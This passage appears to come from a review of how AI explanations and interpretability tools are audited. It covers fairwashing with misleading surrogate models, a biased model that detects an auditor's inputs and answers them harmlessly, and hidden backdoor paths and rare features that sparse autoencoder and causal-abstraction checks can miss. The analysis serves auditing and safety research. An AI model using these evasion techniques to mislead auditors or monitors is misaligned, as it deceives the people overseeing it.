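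| ProPublica Recidivism (race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The models in the table were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, but the search also found such rule lists for a neural network. The recidivism rule list mispredicts about a quarter of the model's decisions, which should make an auditor suspicious. The Adult Income list gives an auditor less reason for suspicion. It also passed a separate check with a tool that ranks features by their influence on decisions, where sex ranked second for the model and last for the rule list.

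Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, mapped the trade-off in more detail. They set a limit on the surrogate's unfairness, found the most faithful surrogate within it, and repeated this for 300 limits. They did so for four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. These are the results for logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model:

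| Dataset | Groups | Neural network's gap in favourable decisions | Surrogate's fidelity, all models and definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | Women and men | 16 points | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Ages 30 to 60 and others | 9 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (recidivism) | African-American and Caucasian | 28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | Women and men | 3 points | Above 90% |

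These surrogates were almost as faithful as ones built with no limit on unfairness. The bound above helps explain why, since halving a 16-point gap never requires reversing more than 4% of decisions, and halving a 28-point gap never requires reversing more than 7%.

Testing such a surrogate on people the company didn't know about mostly fails to expose it, because fidelity and apparent unfairness were similar on new people. Many surrogates also carried over to other models, so a company could keep using an old explanation after updating its model. One surrogate matched its neural network on 95% of people and three other models on 93% to 95%. But that surrogate only had to keep one kind of gap below 5 points when the network's own was about 6, so there was little unfairness to hide.

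### Comparing errors across groups

Comparing fidelity between groups doesn't expose surrogate B, which matches the network on 90% of the men and 90% of the women. The direction of the errors matters too. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that

$$d_g - d_f = E[g(x) - f(x) \mid \text{men}] - E[g(x) - f(x) \mid \text{women}]$$

where an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. For surrogate B, the average error is −0.1 for men and +0.1 for women, and the difference of −0.2 removes the whole gap.

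Unequal fidelity isn't evidence of dishonesty either, since Balagopalan and colleagues found it in ordinary surrogates they built with no intention of hiding anything. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below the average. For surrogates of a whole model, the largest shortfall was 13.5 points. Giving more weight to difficult cases or small groups reduced some of these differences but did not eliminate them.

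*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) compares the types of error. For each group, its detector calculates $T$, the share of the network's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F$, the share of the network's rejections that the surrogate approves. It combines the differences in $T$ and $F$ between the groups into one score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Surrogate A has a $T$ of 90% and an $F$ of 10% in both groups, so its score is zero. For surrogate B, $T$ is 83% for men and 100% for women, and $F$ is 0% for men and 17% for women.

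Surrogate A passes this test, yet it understates the gap by 4 points. A group with approval rate $p$ under the network has an approval rate of $Tp + F(1-p)$ under the surrogate. If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, then

$$d_g = (T - F)\,d_f$$

An imperfect surrogate with evenly spread errors therefore makes an unfair network look fairer, even if the surrogate's builder is honest. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that no surrogate of an unfair model can avoid this. That conclusion is too strong, because a surrogate that reversed five approvals and five rejections in each group would still show the full 20-point gap.

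The detector's threshold has to be high enough not to flag surrogates built in good faith, so some misleading surrogates can also pass. In one test on COMPAS, a model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the detector could present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 10.7 points, half the model's actual gap.

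Another check measures how much unfairness varies among the surrogates the company could have chosen. The 2021 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues searches all surrogates of one type that reach a given fidelity and finds the range of their unfairness. In the lending example, surrogates with 90% fidelity can have any gap from 0 to 40 points, but those with 99% fidelity can only have gaps from 18 to 22. If the range is wide, a small gap in the company's surrogate is weak evidence of a small gap in the network. The range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, as the earlier results would suggest. However, the range only measures how much room there was for fairwashing and can't show whether anyone did it.

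All of these checks require the network's decisions, and most also require each person's group. An auditor who has both can calculate the network's gap without a surrogate. The checks are more useful for deciding whether to trust the surrogate's explanation of the network's decisions.

### Explanations of single decisions

Hiding the real reason is even easier when an explanation covers only one decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who lies about why he turns people away. Suppose he rejects anyone in disguise who is at least 60. He tells a disguised 62-year-old that he was rejected because of the disguise. That explanation fits the decision perfectly, but the bouncer would let in a 49-year-old with the same disguise.

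A company can automatically hide its use of forbidden features when it explains a decision about a person. It makes the decision with its real model, then builds and explains a second model that ignores those features but gives the same answer for that person. A single explanation can never reveal the substitution. The second model is easy to find, since half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden features give the required answer.

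Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) searched for a fairer-looking rule list to explain each rejection of a woman in the Adult Income data. They found one that matched the decision for 92.9% of the women with a light penalty on unfairness and for 100% with the heaviest. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule list can match a woman's rejection and treat the groups equally by rejecting everyone similar to her.

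A company can also change the model instead of the explanation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model detects an auditor's artificial inputs and gives them harmless answers. The altered inputs that LIME generates often describe implausible people, so they can be easy to detect. LIME would then faithfully explain behaviour that real applicants never encounter.

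The way to expose a false reason is to look for two people who differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. One such pair proves that the model uses those features. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on German credit data and replaced four sensitive features of each applicant with those of another. This changed the decision in 4.25% of tests, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

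At these rates, an auditor would need about 107 tests of all four features to have a 99% chance of finding a contradiction, and about 1,700 tests for sex and marital status. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which are correct for a 99.9% chance.) The company can limit how many queries a user makes, and not finding a contradiction doesn't prove that none exists.

### Choosing among true explanations

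Even an auditor with access to a company's code may be unable to tell whether the company chose its explanations selectively. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It may be equally true that she would have got it if she were a man. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another ranks higher under the company's own stated rule, such as "change as few features as possible".

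They generated explanations for a random forest on the Adult Income data and left out those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to change as few features as possible, none of the first ten cases broke it, but 8 of the first 100 did. An auditor checking ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

Quality scores did not help either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one unrestricted run and one that could not change sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run's explanations changed fewer features on average, even though the restriction should make short explanations harder to find. The search method stops at the first explanation that works, so chance often mattered more than the restriction. Rerunning the company's code with the same random seed would reproduce its explanations, but would not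 show whether the company had tried and discarded other seeds.

### When the company answers the auditor's queries

Calculating the network's gap directly works only if the auditor sees the decisions that customers get. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that answers auditors with a fair surrogate and customers with an unfair model. They prove that an auditor who sees only the answers the company gives auditors can't detect this with any number of queries.

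Their solution is to compare some of the answers with an independent source, such as what users see on the public website. In their experiment on Adult Income, the auditor inferred sex from names, which was right 94.2% of the time. Even an honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor needs to see clearly more than that to conclude that the answers were manipulated. With 127 of 750 queries compared this way, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. It tests separately whether the answers are unfair and whether they are manipulated, since either can be true without the other.

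Godinot and colleagues instead have the company answer a large set of queries, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read some of the answers without revealing which. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company has to falsify many more answers than if it knew the auditor's selection. The auditor also includes some queries whose true answers are already known. If 20 of 400 answers are known and the company can't recognise them, the chance of catching it is about 10% if it falsifies 2 answers and 64% if it falsifies 20.

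### Deliberate selection and honest mistakes

An honest developer who fits ten surrogates and publishes the tidiest may mislead an auditor as much as a company that searches for the fairest-looking one. Both could publish the same surrogate, so testing it alone cannot establish intent. The auditor would learn more from knowing which other surrogates were tried and why the developer rejected them.

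Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, reach a similar conclusion about developers who train many equally accurate models and keep the one that suits them. Documentation and test queries don't reveal this selection, and neither do the training data and code, because the chosen model really does result from that data and code. In their analysis, an auditor can identify the selection only if the developer also registered a plan for the search in advance. Registering a plan should also work for surrogates if it fixes the type of surrogate, the random seeds and the rule for choosing among the results. It would also let honest developers show that they had not picked their surrogate for its small gap.

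## Do the metrics hold up when the right answer is known?

A quality score should rank good surrogates above bad ones, but with a real network nobody knows for certain which surrogates are good. Researchers can test a score by building a system whose inner workings they know, fitting surrogates to it, and checking whether the surrogates with the best scores also match those workings most closely. Several studies from 2026 do this for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations, and for simple causal models of how a system works.

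### Sparse autoencoders and their usual scores

For each token, a layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B produces a list of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this list $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_j$:

$$x \approx \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

It often has 32 times as many directions as there are numbers in the list, but for any one token nearly all the weights $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as legal language. A common training loss is

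$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second keeps the number of active features low.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe the usual scores. One is reconstruction error, often given as explained variance, which is R-squared applied to activations. Another is sparsity, the average number of active features per token. The third measures how much the language model's predictions suffer when $\hat x$ replaces $x$:

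$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\hat x}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_x}$$

Here $L_x$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\hat x}$ is its loss with the replica inserted, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations all set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.1 and 12, the score is 0.99. Zeroing a layer raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable replica scores well.

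Reconstruction error also doesn't show which information is missing. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with equal variance, one for the language of a text and one for harmful intent. A replica that keeps only one of them explains 50% of the variance whichever it keeps, but it is useful for detecting harm only if it keeps the number for harmful intent. If harmful intent accounted for 1% of the variance, a replica could drop it and still explain 99%.

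*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two replicas with the same error and sparsity can each preserve a signal that the other distorts. On GPT-2, adding a term for readable signals to the training loss reduced the average distortion of linear predictions by about 11% without increasing reconstruction error. The ordinary autoencoder still preserved some signals better.

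### Recovering features from artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 features. They trained four types of autoencoder and gave each the right number of features and the right sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is worrying for an engineer looking for a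 rare, dangerous behaviour, because its feature would probably be missing.

They also trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B while holding some components at or near random values. These did nearly as well as normal autoencoders:

| Score | Normal | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: can a language model describe what activates a feature? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
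| Sparse probing: can a few features identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: can features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The figures for the partly random autoencoders seem to come mainly from the least restricted version, in which each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Because these autoencoders could learn a great deal, the result doesn't show that random features pass, but it does show that the scores barely separate rough features from better ones.

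### How well benchmarks track the truth

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmarks themselves. The artificial activations came from 16,384 features. Two-thirds of these belonged to hierarchies in which a specific feature could be active only if its more general parent was, and some features were far more common than others. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on the activations, each with room for 4,096 features, and compared them with the truth in two ways:

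- **Direction match** pairs each learned direction with a different true one and averages the cosines of the pairs.
- **Activation match** pairs each learned feature with the true feature it correlates with best, then checks whether the two are active at the same times. The score, called F1, penalises both missed activations and false ones.

The study tested three benchmarks this way. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the $k$ most useful features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. The benchmark then deletes the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the $N$ features that matter most for recognising one class, such as nurses, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other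 classes.

These are the rank correlations between each benchmark and the truth:

| Benchmark | Features used or deleted | Direction match | Activation match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
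| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked direction match fairly well, but it is less useful for choosing between good autoencoders. With 16 features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

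With 500 deletions, better autoencoders tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal. This may be because a good autoencoder represents gender with very few features, so most of the 500 deletions remove something else. But even with the standard ten deletions, a perfect replica built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either measure of the truth, which is lenient. Targeted probe perturbation with 500 deletions correlated positively with one measure and negatively with the other, so a user would have to decide which matters more. It also correlated at 0.71 with direction match when the autoencoders had no room for the test concepts, which suggests it measures something other than quality.

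Random variation is also a problem. When Chanin scored one real autoencoder five times, scores for spurious correlation removal with 500 deletions varied so much that a difference below 0.086 between two autoencoders could be noise. For a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, that threshold was 0.008 or less. In a comparison of four similar designs, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those were basic reconstruction scores.

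### Do the same features come back?

If a feature is a real part of the network, another autoencoder trained on the same network should find it too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, using three language models and four types of autoencoder. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million.

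Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token level with far less data. To compare the features, they paired each one with a partner in the larger run. An autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding activations, so they did the pairing twice. A feature counted as the same only if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

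| Type | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Same feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Agreement between the pairings is weak evidence that two features mean the same thing. For one pair they agreed on, which had a moderate cosine similarity, a language model described one feature as words about medicine and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

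Even the last column may overstate how reproducible features are. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both features have the same position among thousands, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Earlier work that Chanin cites found that only about 30% of features recur when the starting weights differ. Other work has found that the features that don't recur still lie within a reproducible set of directions, so two autoencoders may describe the same information in different ways. That would be of little help to someone who wanted to monitor one particular feature.

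### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a simple model whose parts correspond to parts of the network, so that changing a part of the model has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and stores the subtotal in certain neurons. To test this, we can run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the values of those neurons from the second run into the first. The simple model predicts that the network will now output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the prediction.

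More generally, let $\nu$ be a change to the simple model $g$, let $\mu$ be the matching change to the network $f$, and let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the simple model's terms. The simple model is valid if, for every matching pair of changes,

$$g(Y \mid \text{do}(\nu)) = \tau\left(f(Y \mid \text{do}(\mu))\right)$$

where $Y$ is whatever the experimenter observes and "do" means forcing a variable to a value.

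Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which nobody changes the system's internal values, and it can miss serious errors. Suppose a system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the simple model computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Both give $z = 2x + 3$ for every input. But if an experimenter sets $m$ to 6, the system gives 9 and the simple model gives 7.

Some researchers worry that swapping activations creates effects that never occur in normal use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can activate dormant pathways and give an "illusion" of understanding. Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such effects are real facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the proposed test for illusions would reject the obviously correct explanation in Makelov's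 own example. This weakens the case for the test, but anyone predicting ordinary behaviour still has reason to care whether a pathway is ever active in practice.

### Catching invalid explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more than 30 metrics can distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. It uses ten systems with accepted simple explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a microprocessor and a small transformer built to sort numbers, and creates invalid versions of each explanation. Metrics based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not reliably separate the two, but some causal metrics did.

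They propose the causal abstraction error, a metric that averages the mismatch between the two sides of the equation above over randomly chosen changes. It includes a faithfulness test, which disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. This should make no difference if those parts are irrelevant.

Six smaller experiments used errors that are invisible in normal operation:

| Error in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal abstraction error, no faithfulness test | Causal abstraction error, with test |
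| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a resource that affects the result | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Leaves out a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is wrong about states that never normally occur | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Treats a cause as a side effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

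The backup path is the most relevant to safety. The explanation says that an input $x$ sets $m$, which sets the output $y$. In fact the output is

$$y = m \lor (a \oplus b)$$

so $y$ is also 1 whenever exactly one of two omitted parts, $a$ and $b$, is on. In normal operation this never happens, and changes to $x$ and $m$ can't reveal it. The faithfulness test sets $a$ and $b$ at random. They differ half the time, and if $m$ is 0 half the time, each trial has a one-in-four chance of exposing the path. Ten trials would miss it only about 6% of the time.

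A real backdoor could be much harder to find. If the path opened only when 20 parts had one particular pattern of on and off, a random setting would open it about once in a million trials. Méloux and colleagues also found that rarer errors take longer to find, as with rare drone collisions. About 30 changes were enough to detect the errors in most of their systems. An error that affects a share $p$ of the changes takes about $3/p$ changes to find with 95% probability, whatever the size of the network.

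The figure of 30 also comes from comparing scores for invalid explanations with scores for valid ones. Someone with a single explanation of unknown quality can't make that comparison and has to choose a cut-off. The proposed cut-offs are at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one, but they come from results on the same systems.

Fewer systems support the faithfulness test than the overall results suggest. In most of the ten systems, the explanation leaves nothing out, so the test has nothing to disturb. The clearest evidence comes from the first two rows of the table, where the researchers designed the errors themselves. For the states that never normally occur, the test made the error harder to detect, because disturbing the omitted parts also made the valid explanation look worse.

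A causal metric also depends on the translation $\tau$. In the example with $z = 2x + 3$, the invalid model would become valid if the translation multiplied the system's $m$ by 1.5. That would be a harmless change of units, but a sufficiently complicated translation can make a bad explanation count as valid. Méloux and colleagues restrict the translations they allow, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

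### Do artificial systems resemble real networks?

All these tests use artificial data built from a fixed list of features that are simply added together. A real language model may not be built that way, and if it isn't, we learn little about it by recovering such a list from artificial data. The results also depend on the details of the artificial model. When Chanin varied them, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and direction match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

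This objection weakens the evidence from a benchmark's successes more than from its failures. Sparse autoencoders are designed for activations that are sums of a few features, so artificial activations of this kind should be an easy case. If a benchmark marks down a perfect replica there, nobody should trust it without a good reason on a real network, where the right answer is unknown. Passing the easy case is much weaker evidence about how a benchmark will do on a real network.

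There is also some evidence from a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Its scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 deletions fell as autoencoder training continued, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. The artificial tests had already given reasons to distrust both metrics.

### Sparse autoencoders on real safety tasks

Another way to avoid the objection is to use tasks where we know the right answer but not how the network works. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing ways to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They compared linear probes, which use the raw activations, with classifiers that used autoencoder features. The unfamiliar test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping, and harmless requests that looked harmful.

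The linear probe was almost perfect, with a ROC AUC of 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations. These scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had lost information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the drop in score.

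Other comparisons are not much more favourable to autoencoders. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested how well autoencoder features from one layer detect lies told by Gemma-2-27B. On most datasets, the features did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse, although they improved some results when the model was under pressure to give harmful answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes win on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods does not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

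Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most comparisons use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, which may undervalue autoencoders. This criticism is fair for some tests, but the DeepMind prompts differed from the training data, and the autoencoders did worse on them. *Takeaways* also reports no consistent advantage for autoencoders under difficult conditions.

Autoencoders may be more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. While building their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. This advantage may not be unique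 to autoencoders, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar flaws with simpler methods.
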